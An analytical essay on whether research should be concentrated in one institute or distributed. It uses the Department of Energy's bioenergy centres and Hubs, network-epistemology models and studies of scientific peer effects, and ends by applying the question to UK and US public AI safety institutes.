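The Department of Energy's centres come fairly close to a test of one building against many, though the department did not set out to run one. The three Bioenergy Research Centers had equal budgets but different layouts, and the five Energy Innovation Hubs also varied in layout.

### Three centres with the same money

The department wanted the bioenergy centres to work out how to make fuel from grass, wood and crop waste. Plant cell walls are tough, and extracting the sugars that microbes can ferment is expensive. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force reported that most or all of the applicants used the same 2005 workshop report as their roadmap, so the three winners began with very similar goals. Each received $10 million in start-up money as well as its $25 million a year.

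Slater, Simmons and colleagues (2015), in *The DOE Bioenergy Research Centers*, a joint account by staff from all three, describe how the centres were organised:

| Centre | Lead institution | Where the people worked |
|---|---|---|
| Joint BioEnergy Institute (JBEI) | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Nearly all researchers from seven partner institutions at one site in Emeryville, California |
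| Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center (GLBRC) | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Mainly at Wisconsin and Michigan State University, with 16 other member institutions at various times |
| BioEnergy Science Center (BESC) | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | At 18 partners across the country |

JBEI is a useful case because it brought staff from four national laboratories and three academic institutions to one site without merging the institutions. BESC deliberately spread its researchers across many sites so that it could recruit specialists wherever they worked, and it added or dropped about five partners over the years. Gilna, Lynd and colleagues (2017), in *Progress in understanding and overcoming biomass recalcitrance*, still described it as a "virtual center" after a decade.

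### Papers, patents and licences

In their first seven years the three centres together published nearly 1,900 papers, according to Slater and colleagues. About a tenth appeared in journals with an impact factor above 9, which means that papers in those journals are cited unusually often. For 2007 to 2017, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bioenergy Research Centers* lists 2,696 papers, 101 patents, 199 licences or options and 14 spin-off companies.

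These totals don't separate the centres, but figures from JBEI give a rough idea of its share. Berkeley Lab's *JBEI Joins Elite 100/500 Club* (2015) announced the institute's 500th paper and 100th patent application in October 2015. By then JBEI had also granted more than 60 licences, Berkeley Lab reported. The joint totals for that month must lie somewhere between those for the first seven years and those for 2017, which puts limits on JBEI's share:

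| Output | JBEI, October 2015 | All three, first seven years | All three, 2007–2017 | JBEI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 500 | nearly 1,900 | 2,696 | 19–26% |
| Patent applications | 100 | nearly 250 | 397 | 25–40% |
| Licences | over 60 | over 100 | 199, including options | 30–60% |

The true shares are probably nearer the higher figures, because October 2015 is closer to the date of the earlier totals. The centre with one site therefore seems to have published less than an equal share (33%) of the papers, but it may have licensed more than that share of the technology.

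GLBRC seems to have published the most. According to an undated article from the Wisconsin Technology Council, it produced 530 of the first 1,100 or so papers, nearly half. If the shares stayed roughly constant, BESC published a little over a quarter of the papers, about as many as JBEI. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different years, but it doesn't suggest that a scattered centre published much less than one in a single building.

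Staffing may explain most of the difference in papers. JBEI had 25% of the three centres' senior investigators, close to its share of the papers, while GLBRC had 40%.

JBEI's stronger record on licences might come from working in one place. A biologist who sits near an engineer may learn sooner which discoveries a company could use. But JBEI also had its own commercialisation team and an economic model of a fuel plant, which its researchers used to see how their work would affect costs. It worked on replacements for petrol, diesel and jet fuel, while GLBRC spent much of its effort studying the environmental effects of growing fuel crops, a subject that produces papers but few patents.

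### Did the single site integrate its fields better?

Papers and licences are poor measures of integration, which was the main reason for putting people together. Slater and colleagues report that 35% of BESC's papers had authors from more than one institution, and that about 70% of GLBRC's were collaborative. GLBRC's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean it was better integrated, because it appears to include joint papers by laboratories on the same campus. GLBRC took four years to reach that level, a delay similar to the one at Jussieu.

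They give no such figure for JBEI, and it would be hard to interpret if they did. A paper by a Berkeley Lab chemist and a Sandia biologist would count as a collaboration between institutions, though they might share a lab bench in Emeryville. The same percentage could mean that co-location had worked at JBEI and that BESC had overcome being spread across sites.

Some of the research shows integration at a distance. BESC's plant scientists found that altering genes involved in making pectin, a very small part of the woody cell wall, helped release sugar from plants. In another BESC study, removing pectin-digesting genes from a bacterium made it worse at breaking down plant material. Together, these results suggested that pectin matters much more than its quantity implies. Four of the bacterial study's six authors also worked on one of the plant studies, so this integration may have depended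 on a few people who knew both subjects rather than on the network as a whole.

JBEI's researchers built tools that its divisions shared. One group developed software for designing DNA, and scientists from three divisions submitted more than 75 designs to the associated service. JBEI's plant and technology divisions also copied about 400 of the 450 genes for one family of cell-wall enzymes in a common laboratory plant. Both are good examples of integration inside one building, but the tools were also useful elsewhere. The University of Edinburgh adopted the software, and GLBRC used JBEI's mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules by weight, in joint work on enzymes.

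The three centres each preferred a different chemical treatment for softening plants before extracting sugar, and they worked together to compare the treatments on the same corn stalks and leaves with the same measurements. JBEI's treatment, which uses salts that are liquid at low temperatures, gave more sugar than the ammonia and acid treatments, but its best liquids came from petroleum and the process had to recycle them cheaply. This result is almost no help in judging whether JBEI chose well by putting its staff in Emeryville.

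### Why three centres can't isolate location

Even if location had no effect, the single-site centre would come first on any given measure one time in three. If papers, patents and licences were independent measures, it would come first on at least one of them by luck 70% of the time. They aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but coming first on one of them would still be weak evidence that having a single site helps.

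Besides location, the centres also differed in their lead institutions, chemical methods and mixtures of professors and laboratory staff. Some of the work could not be done on one site. BESC planted a thousand genetically varied poplars in three environments, and GLBRC ran field experiments on fuel crops. A centre that does more field work will need more sites and will produce results more slowly than one that studies bacteria in a laboratory.

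The centres also did not work independently of each other. The Joint Genome Institute, a department facility in California, spent 30% of its effort on sequencing DNA for them, and when one centre needed less than its allotment, the others could use the rest. If JBEI made a discovery using one of GLBRC's enzymes, centres with both layouts had contributed to it.

The reviews were not much help in comparing the centres. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force found that reviewers had assessed the three centres separately until the third year, although the department considered them part of one programme. A panel that sees only one centre can judge whether it is doing well, but has no common standard for comparing it with the others. The task force wanted a single committee to review all three periodically. It also wanted reviewers to assess how well each centre worked as a team,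 which would have been closer to measuring integration.

The department renewed all three centres in 2012, again at $25 million a year. New applicants could not compete for the money. The decision suggests that none of the three arrangements had failed badly, but it doesn't show which worked best.

### Five Hubs and their fortunes

The Hubs offer a less controlled comparison because they worked on different problems, and different offices of the department supervised them. U.S. Department of Energy's *A Comparison of Research Center Funding Modalities* (2015) gives the terms on which it renewed two of them. The table combines these with what the task force, auditors and directors reported about the five:

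| Hub | Lead institution | Sites | Original funding | Position in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels from sunlight | California Institute of Technology, with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Two purpose-built laboratories, in Pasadena and Berkeley | About $25 million a year | Renewed at $15 million a year for up to five years |
| Buildings | Pennsylvania State University | University Park and the Philadelphia Navy Yard | $122 million over five years | No longer a Hub; continued as a $10 million consortium |
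| Nuclear simulation (CASL) | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Leaders at Oak Ridge, other staff at ten founding partners | $24 million a year | Renewed at up to $121.5 million over five years |
| Batteries | Argonne National Laboratory | 14 partner institutions | Up to $25 million a year | In its first term |
| Critical materials | Ames Laboratory | Four national laboratories, seven universities and six companies | Up to $25 million a year | In its first term |

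Steven Chu originally wanted each Hub in one building, but none of the five put everyone together, so they can't show how a fully co-located Hub would have done. They only allow a comparison between centres with a stronger physical base and centres that were more spread out.

On that comparison, the dispersed nuclear Hub did best. Its renewal was worth up to $24.3 million a year, almost exactly what it had before. The sunlight Hub had two laboratories built for its research, but its annual budget fell by about 40%. These budgets are not a reliable way to rank the Hubs' science. The sunlight Hub changed its goal at the same time, from making hydrogen to turning carbon dioxide into liquid fuel, a harder problem that its director described as nearer to basic research. It had also met its first aim, a device that made hydrogen from sunlight ten times more efficiently than plants store energy.

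### The Hub with 200 buildings

The buildings Hub had the most impressive physical site. Its job was to find ways to cut buildings' energy use, and its site, the Philadelphia Navy Yard, had more than 200 buildings, old and new, on 1,200 acres with their own power grid. When Penn State's consortium won the award, Brookings' *Energy (and Economic) Transformation Come to the Philadelphia Navy Yard* called it a "masterstroke" and suggested that the site had counted heavily in its favour.

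By 2014 Congress had stopped calling the project a Hub, and the department had reduced the project's scope. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Department of Energy Oversight* (2015), Randy Weber, who chaired the House energy subcommittee, blamed "cost, poor performance, and a lack of clear goals" but gave no supporting figures. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force also reported that Congress had raised problems with the Hub's management.

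Unclear goals are a believable explanation. According to Brookings, the project was an experiment in energy efficiency, regional economic development and local revitalisation, and it was meant to align money from six economic development agencies. A researcher who wants to test a ventilation system and an official who wants to attract employers can both have good reasons to use the Navy Yard, but they may disagree about how to spend the money.

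Performance measures are another possible cause. In 2013 the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that the Office of Nuclear Energy had set them for CASL, while the offices in charge of the buildings and sunlight Hubs had set none for theirs. Clear measures may have helped CASL show that it deserved renewal. But they can't have been essential, because the sunlight Hub was renewed too.

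The same audit found that all three Hubs reported meeting their goals on time. Only months later, the buildings Hub lost most of its role. Reports of completed milestones, including CASL's 541, are therefore poor evidence of success.

The Hub's failure does not show that co-location is useless, because nothing in the accounts of its problems suggests that its specialists worked side by side. University Park is about three hours' drive from Philadelphia, and the consortium included scientists from Princeton, Rutgers and other universities. The Navy Yard was valuable mainly as something to experiment on. The Hub's failure shows instead that an excellent site can't make up for weak management or confused aims.

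### What the task force wanted instead

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force compared the Hubs and the bioenergy centres with the department's other ways of funding research. It considered the bioenergy centres and some of the Hubs good examples, and found weaker performance among the other Hubs. For large centres it recommended:

- a senior leader who works on site, has the respect of scientists and manages the project as well as the research;
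- ambitious but realistic goals, with milestones and a formal procedure for changing the plan;
- a review halfway through each five-year term, with the power to cut or end the funding in the first;
- a gradual increase in spending at the start and a gradual decrease at the end.

Requiring an on-site leader is much less demanding than requiring every researcher to move. CASL met the first requirement with its director at Oak Ridge and most of its staff elsewhere. A centre in one building could fail to meet it if, for example, its director was a professor who came in one day a week.

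The task force said that a Hub may be the wrong choice where resources can't be brought together in "a large, centralized Hub", so its members evidently still thought of a Hub as having a strong centre. But they attributed the Hubs' troubles to badly chosen problems, vague measures of success and uneven project management by the department. They also noticed a clash of cultures, especially when universities led large projects. They thought project management came naturally to national laboratories.

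That last point is hard to reconcile with the department's renewals of GLBRC and the sunlight Hub, which universities also led. The task force based its conclusions on documents, presentations and conversations with officials and the centres' directors, so they are the judgements of experienced people rather than measurements of what made centres succeed.

The task force gave its warmest praise to much smaller centres, which it called "very successful". These were the 46 Energy Frontier Research Centers that the department had started in 2009, each with $2 million to $4.5 million a year. Many drew their members from several institutions. An earlier review had concluded that they made progress which separate grants to the same scientists would probably not have produced. A team with 12 to 25 senior investigators is easier to manage than a Hub with 60, so some of the trouble with the Hubs may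 have come from their size. Cummings and Kiesler's later finding about large groups is consistent with this.

The smaller centres would also make a better comparison than the three bioenergy centres. In the department's open competition in 2014, 22 of the 46 smaller centres won renewal and 24 did not. Comparing the two groups' layouts could show whether centres with one site won more often, though the selection effect would remain.

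### What the directors told Congress

In June 2015 the directors of the four remaining Hubs explained to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology why their centres worked. They talked mostly about having a narrow goal, combining basic and applied research, and getting advice from companies early. None of them gave a shared building as the reason in their spoken testimony.

George Crabtree, who directed the battery Hub, said that its 150 researchers at 14 institutions began by building the personal relationships that good communication needs. They spent about a year and a half exploring many kinds of battery, then concentrated on four designs. The Hub also stopped work on lithium-oxygen batteries and moved into other areas. A large, dispersed consortium could evidently drop a line of research, which is supposed to be easier when everyone has the same employer.

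Crabtree did say, when asked, that local access made a difference to companies. His staff often visited the manufacturer Johnson Controls, just across the state line from Argonne, and spent three full days there discussing what sort of prototype it would want to make. But this was a case of being near an industrial partner, and the staff used it for planned visits rather than chance meetings.

Harry Atwater's account of the sunlight Hub comes closest to the traditional argument for working in close quarters. In 2013, two of its project teams, one that could test materials very quickly and one that studied catalysts, combined their methods. They made and screened large numbers of four-element materials in weeks, work that normally takes years. Atwater credited the integrated Hub, but did not say whether the two teams shared a laboratory.

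Alex King made the boldest claim, telling the committee that his critical materials Hub had achieved in two years what typically takes twenty. The Hub had more than 300 researchers and support staff in 17 organisations. In one of his examples, researchers had used computer models to find 12 candidates for a material that emits green light, and an industrial partner immediately rejected nine as unsuitable for its products. King reasoned that if testing 12 compounds takes 20 years, testing three takes five, so talking to the partner had saved 15 years.

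His arithmetic assumes that researchers would test the compounds one after another, and the Hub had not yet brought a replacement material into commercial use. AIP's *House Hearing Finds Support for DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2015) repeated the comparison between two years and twenty but left out King's qualification that it applied to "a few well-selected cases". The example is still useful because it shows how the time was saved. Researchers asked the right person a question before starting the experiments, which they could have done by phone.

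All four directors had an interest in making their Hubs look successful to the people who controlled their budgets, so their accounts are better evidence of how the Hubs operated than of how well they performed. Although they had reason to praise the Hub model, they said little about co-location, its original central feature.

### Later decisions about location

The department opened the next round of its bioenergy programme to competition in 2017 and chose four centres. JBEI won again, as Berkeley Lab reported, and Oak Ridge won with a new centre that succeeded BESC, according to Oak Ridge Today. GLBRC also continued. The institutions behind the single-site, distributed and university-based centres were therefore all still in the programme after a decade, and the department had not made JBEI's arrangement the standard.

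Congress's 2018 rules for the Hubs were similarly flexible, preferring a single location without requiring it.

Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *Bioenergy Research Centers at a Glance* (2025) reports that the bioenergy programme had produced 5,303 papers, 332 patents and 27 start-ups by July 2025. These totals again combine all the centres. Separate counts for each centre, along with its number of staff and the share of its papers that joined different disciplines, would be more useful for judging the effect of location.

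## What does a research field lose by concentrating in one place?

The energy centres' papers and patents don't show how the centres affect people working on the same problem elsewhere. A centre could build an excellent record while its field got worse, for example by hiring the best people from twenty universities and leaving nobody there to train students or try a different idea. A funder has to weigh such losses against what the centre gains by putting people together, which may be less than its advocates assume.

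### Specialists who won't move

Some specialists will turn down a post at a new centre because of a partner's job, or because they have spent ten years equipping a laboratory where they are. Suppose a centre wants ten specialists in a subject and one in three would move. It would have to go about thirty names down its list to fill the posts, whereas a network could fund the first ten at their own universities. The field loses little if the thirtieth specialist is nearly as good as the tenth. But if only twelve people in the world know the subject, the centre will hire about four of them and leave six posts empty.

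The spread of BITNET, an early computer network that carried email and files between universities, suggests that researchers outside the leading institutions can contribute a lot once communication is easy. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 American universities that published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. The universities joined in different years, so Agrawal and Goldfarb could compare pairs in which both had joined with pairs in which one or neither had.

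Once both universities in a pair had joined the network, their rate of joint publication rose by about 40%. The absolute increase was small, at 0.07 percentage points a year, or about 24 extra pairs if all 36,315 possible pairs had joined. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the network was responsible, because collaboration did not increase when only one university joined and did not begin to rise before both had.

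The increase was much larger for some pairs than for others. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three equal groups by their earlier research funding. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133%, while pairs of top universities showed no clear increase. Middle universities that joined also published more in total, but those in the top and bottom groups did not. Agrawal and Goldfarb favour specialisation as the explanation, since a top university could run an experiment on its expensive equipment and send the data to a less wealthy university for analysis.

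A funder that put all its money into a few leading institutions would lose some of these partners. However, the effect was several times greater when the top and middle universities were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Email seems to have added to face-to-face contact more than it replaced it. A centre in a city with several universities might therefore get much of the benefit of outside partners without hiring them. This would be harder for a centre on an isolated site.

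The study can't show that BITNET increased the total amount of research, because the seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers. Agrawal and Goldfarb also couldn't fully rule out that universities joined because their researchers already planned to collaborate. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) partly addresses the first limitation. It found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly through joint patents by new teams. Easier communication apparently helped people start working together as well as continue existing collaborations.

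#### Shared equipment

The best reason to concentrate despite these losses is that some equipment is too expensive to duplicate. Suppose an instrument costs $5 million and can run for 5,000 hours a year, and each of five groups needs it for 800 hours. One shared instrument would be in use for 80% of its available hours, while five separate ones would each be in use for 16% and would cost an extra $20 million, most of a year's budget for one of the energy centres. A shared instrument can also justify a full-time engineer who knows it well.

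But this is mainly an argument for concentrating machines. Users can visit an instrument or post their samples to it, as the three bioenergy centres did when they shared one DNA sequencing facility. It also applies to people when they have to adjust the instrument every day or when a sample spoils within an hour.

A centre can also offset some of the loss to outside institutions by training people who later leave. Agrawal and Goldfarb examined the careers of the researchers in 163 of the collaborations and found that a significant fraction were between people who had once worked at the same institution, mostly as professor and student. A student who leaves a central institute for a distant university may therefore remain a collaborator for years.

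### How a well-connected group can drop the better method

Concentration could also reduce the variety of approaches in a field. If everyone hears about a disappointing result on the day it happens, they may all give up on an idea that deserved another try. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this possibility in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a simple model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

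In the model, researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They repeat the following steps:

1. Each researcher has a belief, expressed as a probability, that the new method is better.
2. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 try the new method, and the rest use the old one, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Each researcher sees her own results and those of the colleagues she has links with.
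4. Everyone updates their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The process ends when everyone is almost certain that the new method is better, or when nobody is using it. In the second case, the group will never get the evidence that could change its mind.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, and a new treatment that really is better. An experiment on it has a 40% chance of a bad result if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each bad result therefore multiplies a researcher's odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Only C and D believe in the treatment enough to try it, and both get bad results:

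| Researcher | Belief at the start | If everyone shares results | If nobody shares results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Two bad results reduce them to 0.86, a belief of 0.46. If the four share their results, D stops and the group abandons the better treatment for good. This will happen 16% of the time, since two independent experiments each have a 40% chance of a bad result.

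If D knows only about her own experiment, her belief falls to 0.56 and she tries again, with a 60% chance of a good result. But complete isolation would not help the others. B never tries the treatment himself, so he can only learn that it works from someone who does. The group does best with enough contact for good results to spread eventually, but not so much that everyone decides against the treatment after one unlucky week.

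Zollman then ran thousands of simulations with small groups. Researchers in a ring, who each saw the results of only two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than researchers who all saw each other's results. Adding one person with links to everyone made the ring less reliable. He also tested every possible network of six people. Networks with fewer links were generally more reliable, as long as nobody was cut off, but they were also slower, sometimes by a lot, because good results took longer to spread too.

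In this model, two researchers are linked if one knows the other's results, which doesn't require a shared building. Researchers on different continents read the same journals, and a distributed centre with a good data platform could link everyone. Co-location probably matters most for results that never reach a journal, such as failed experiments. Colleagues in the same building can hear about a failure in conversation, while a rival in another city may keep trying the same experiment.

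### How hard does the problem have to be?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of assumptions and found that the advantage of fewer links usually disappeared. Zollman had set the old method's success rate at 50% and the new one's at 50.1%. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 attempts per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and to zero when it succeeded 52.5% of the time.

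Larger groups also gained less, as Rosenstock and colleagues found when they compared two groups of 100, the size of a large research centre, using Zollman's original success rates:

| Group of 100 | Settled on the better method | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all results | 99.12% | 20 |
| Ring | 100% | 1,977 |

If each round took a month, the fully connected group would finish in under two years and the ring in about 165 years. Few funders would accept that delay to avoid an error rate of less than 1%, especially when choosing the wrong method would mean losing one success in a thousand.

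The effect remains when the methods perform almost equally well, there are few researchers, and each round produces little data. Some real research meets these conditions. For example, eight chemists who can each make and test three catalysts a year have very little data, so an unlucky run could easily mislead them. The result is more of a concern for a small new field than for a large one with plenty of experiments.

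Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to solve a shortage of data by hiding some of it. They suggest that groups should instead demand more evidence before abandoning a method, or include people who keep exploring an option that seems worse. In a related model they describe, with groups of eight, the ring did better than the fully connected group when researchers tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but worse when they tried it 35% of the time.

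The strongest argument for a single institute is that a director who controls the budget can pay two teams to pursue rival methods for three years, whatever the early results, and let them share everything they find. In a loose network, each researcher may choose the method that looks best to her, and nobody is responsible for making sure that work on the other continues. But a director can also close the rival team on a whim, so the centre would need to protect that team's funding in advance.

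Zollman has since accepted that the benefit of variety depends on how hard the problem is. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) also warns that the social arrangements that preserve variety delay agreement, and that some can split a community into opposing camps. Zollman (2009) had earlier shown, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, that either limited information or strong initial beliefs could keep several approaches going for a while, but that groups with both never reached agreement. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also count slow agreement on a successful theory as a harm to science.

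#### Experiments with people

Experiments have not settled whether real groups behave like the simulated ones. In a typical experiment, participants search for the best of many possible solutions and can see how well some of the others are doing. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. Accounts of a later experiment by Mason and Watts conflict. Zollman's review lists it among those showing that limited information can help, but *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that better-connected groups earned more, even on complex problems.

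The same 2026 paper reports a finding by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer that is more useful for planning a centre. Groups that communicated intermittently could outperform groups in constant contact, because people explored independently between exchanges. A centre whose members meet for one week every two months has a similar rhythm, although its gaps are much longer than those in a laboratory experiment. If the finding carries over, some of the time distant colleagues spend out of touch could be useful.

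### Overlapping teams and eminent leaders

Biomedical research provides some evidence about real fields. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2018) checked 51,292 published claims about drug-gene interactions against the results of a large experimental programme. Widely agreed claims replicated 45% more often than expected by chance, and claims that appeared only once replicated 19% more often. But claims from centralised communities, where the same people worked in overlapping teams, were less likely to replicate even when many papers supported them.

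A likely reason is that ten papers by overlapping teams are not ten independent checks. If the teams share a method with a hidden flaw, each new paper repeats the error and makes it look better established. Danchev and colleagues found that decentralised communities had more independent teams and used more varied methods.

Their measure of centralisation describes who works with whom and does not directly measure location. A distributed centre whose members all write papers together could have the same problem, and a large institute could avoid it by keeping two groups separate. Still, people in one building tend to collaborate more with each other, and at least at Jussieu they also came to read more of the same literature. Concentration therefore probably makes independent checking harder unless somebody plans for it.

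A field can also lose ideas from outsiders who never enter it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. It used the topics of papers to identify the subfields in which each scientist had worked.

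After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. Most of the newcomers came from other fields rather than from the scientist's established competitors. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

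Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that eminent scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. The prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have been enough to deter outsiders. After an eminent scientist died, fewer newcomers entered the field when the remaining collaborators were a tight-knit group or could limit access to funding and journals.

This is a reason to be cautious about an institute that employs most of a field's leading people. Its director would probably have more control over money and jobs than the typical eminent scientist in the study, and its staff would form the kind of tight-knit group that outsiders found hard to enter. The researchers warn against applying their findings to "big science" fields that a few very large teams dominate, such as particle physics. A large centre falls between those fields and the small biomedical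 groups in the study.

This objection is weaker for a field that barely exists yet, because there are no established leaders for newcomers to fear. A well-known scientist with a secure budget may also persuade people from other fields to join. The drop in collaborators' papers after a leading scientist dies also shows that such scientists sustain a good deal of work while they are alive. A funder could accept this case for concentration at the start and still limit the director's term, or reserve part of the budget for groups outside the institute.

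### How much do good neighbours help?

Concentration may also bring less benefit than it appears to. Productive scientists often work in the same departments, but this could be because good departments hire people who are already productive.

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, so many of those who stayed lost colleagues for reasons unrelated to their own work. Some departments lost outstanding scientists, while others lost nobody. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used records of all the scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to follow the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. It found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones, made them less productive.

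Waldinger's study of German professors in the 1930s is some of the best evidence against assuming that scientists get better by working alongside excellent colleagues. It also fits the record of the laboratories at Jussieu, which changed partners when they moved but published no less. However, the German professors largely ran their own research, and someone who doesn't depend on a colleague's work will lose little when that colleague leaves. A catalyst chemist who relies on a modeller may have to stop if the modeller leaves. Waldinger also measured individual productivity, whereas a centre that integrates several fields is trying to produce something that none of its members could produce alone.

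Two results in another version of Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* support the case for concentration. The quality of a department was very important for its PhD students, who did not yet have a professional network elsewhere. Professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, but not on their department. A shared building may therefore help a centre with many young researchers more than one that mostly recruits established professors. Proximity also affects who becomes a co-author, so an institute could help its professors indirectly by introducing them to better partners.

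More recently, Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, separated a university's effect on the productivity of its economics and finance professors from what the professors brought with them. Working at one of the top 25 universities made professors more productive in the 1970s. The effect was weaker in the 1980s and had disappeared by the 1990s.

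Kim and colleagues say the decline happened because physical access to productive colleagues became less important. Salary data in their 2006 working paper offer some support for this, since salaries rose most at the universities where the benefit of being there had fallen most. If professors no longer need to be at a particular university to work with its best people, they can leave more easily, and the university has to pay more to keep them.

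Economists can work apart more easily than most researchers, because they can do most of their work on a computer and send the results to a co-author. The decline in elite universities' advantage may therefore apply more to a centre's modellers than to its experimental chemists. The study also compared elite universities with others that still gave their economists colleagues and seminars, so it doesn't show that economists would be as productive with nobody around them.

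#### Critical mass

Supporters of large institutes often argue that a group needs a critical mass, a minimum size below which it can't work properly. This is plausible for some things. Suppose one researcher in twenty knows a rare technique. A group of 20 has a 64% chance of including someone who knows it, a group of 60 has a 95% chance, and a group of 100 has a 99% chance. After the first few dozen people, adding more raises the chance very little.

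A group below the critical size might gain a lot from sharing a site with another. Five groups that each need a statistician one day a week could together employ one full-time, which none could justify alone. But this is a reason to make each site large enough, which may still allow for several sites. If 60 people are enough, a field with 300 researchers could have five adequate sites and keep some independence between them. A field with only 40 researchers would have a much stronger reason to choose a single site.

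Waldinger's study, which looked at both the number and the quality of a scientist's colleagues, also gives some reason to doubt that having more colleagues makes much difference by itself. But the departments that lost people may have remained above any critical size. Critical mass could also matter for running a big instrument or a joint project without affecting how many papers each professor publishes.

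### Why Bell Labs and the Human Genome Project can't settle the matter

Supporters of a single site often cite Bell Labs, while supporters of networks can cite the Human Genome Project. Both succeeded, but at different kinds of task. The genome project's work was easy to divide, whereas inventing the transistor meant finding out what to make as well as how to make it. Bell Labs also had steady money from AT&T's telephone monopoly, so it isn't clear how much of its success came from having people close together.

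The Human Genome Project was a network, but some of its members, such as the Sanger Centre, gathered many specialists and machines on one site. One could therefore cite it in favour of either distributed networks or co-location.

A larger problem is that people pick these examples because they succeeded, as with the Energy Department's models for its Hubs. Suppose that funders had started 20 single-site laboratories and 200 networks, and that two of the laboratories and ten of the networks became famous. Counting famous cases would favour the networks five to one, even though 10% of the laboratories and only 5% of the networks had succeeded. If funders had instead started 200 laboratories and 20 networks, the same count would favour the laboratories. We can't tell from the famous cases which arrangement works more often unless we also know how many of each were tried.

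Few people remember the research centres that failed. A disappointing laboratory may close after a few years and leave an empty building and some former staff. A disappointing network can leave even less, since its members return to other projects at the universities where they already worked. If failed networks are harder to notice, the surviving ones will make networks look more reliable than they are. But a large institute that achieves little may survive for decades because closing it would eliminate hundreds of jobs, and nobody would record it as a failure.

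A fairer comparison would start from a list that a funder made before it knew the results. The Department of Energy's list of 46 smaller centres is such a list, because it includes the centres that later lost their funding.

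## Should public AI safety research be put in one institute?

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some work on alignment, which means making a system behave as its developers intend. Others test whether a system could, for example, help someone attack a hospital's computers. A government that wants more of this work can gather researchers in one institute or pay them to work where they already are. The US Department of Energy faced much the same choice in 2009.

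### Who does the work now

The United Kingdom does public AI safety research both in one central institute and elsewhere. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, reports having more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, about three times that of an energy Hub. Its staff test leading models before companies release them, and study subjects such as cyber attacks and how to control a system that doesn't behave as intended. They also have priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing.

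AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds researchers elsewhere. AISI says the fund is worth over £27 million and comes from a coalition that includes government bodies in Canada and Australia, charities and several AI companies. In February 2026 the UK government announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries, and a £5.6 million contribution from OpenAI. Even if those projects used the whole fund, the average grant would be only about £450,000. AISI says grantees can also get computing time and discuss ideas with an AISI researcher.

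This is a much looser network than any of the energy centres. If each project had three researchers (an invented figure), the 180 people would form 16,110 possible pairs, of which only 180 (about 1%) would work on the same project. That does little harm if the projects are independent. But AISI's own researchers are probably the only people able to notice when two projects could help each other.

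New British funding is also going to several places. In October 2026 the government promised AISI an extra £120 million and a new AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also lists £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents (agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own) and a new AI cyber security centre in Manchester. AISI is the best-funded body of its kind in the world, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, but the government evidently doesn't want it to do all the work.

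AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and is the main government contact for companies on testing and joint research, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

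Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings, while others think it could bring more money and attention. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed. The renamed centre still publishes some work, including guidance, announced by NIST, on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

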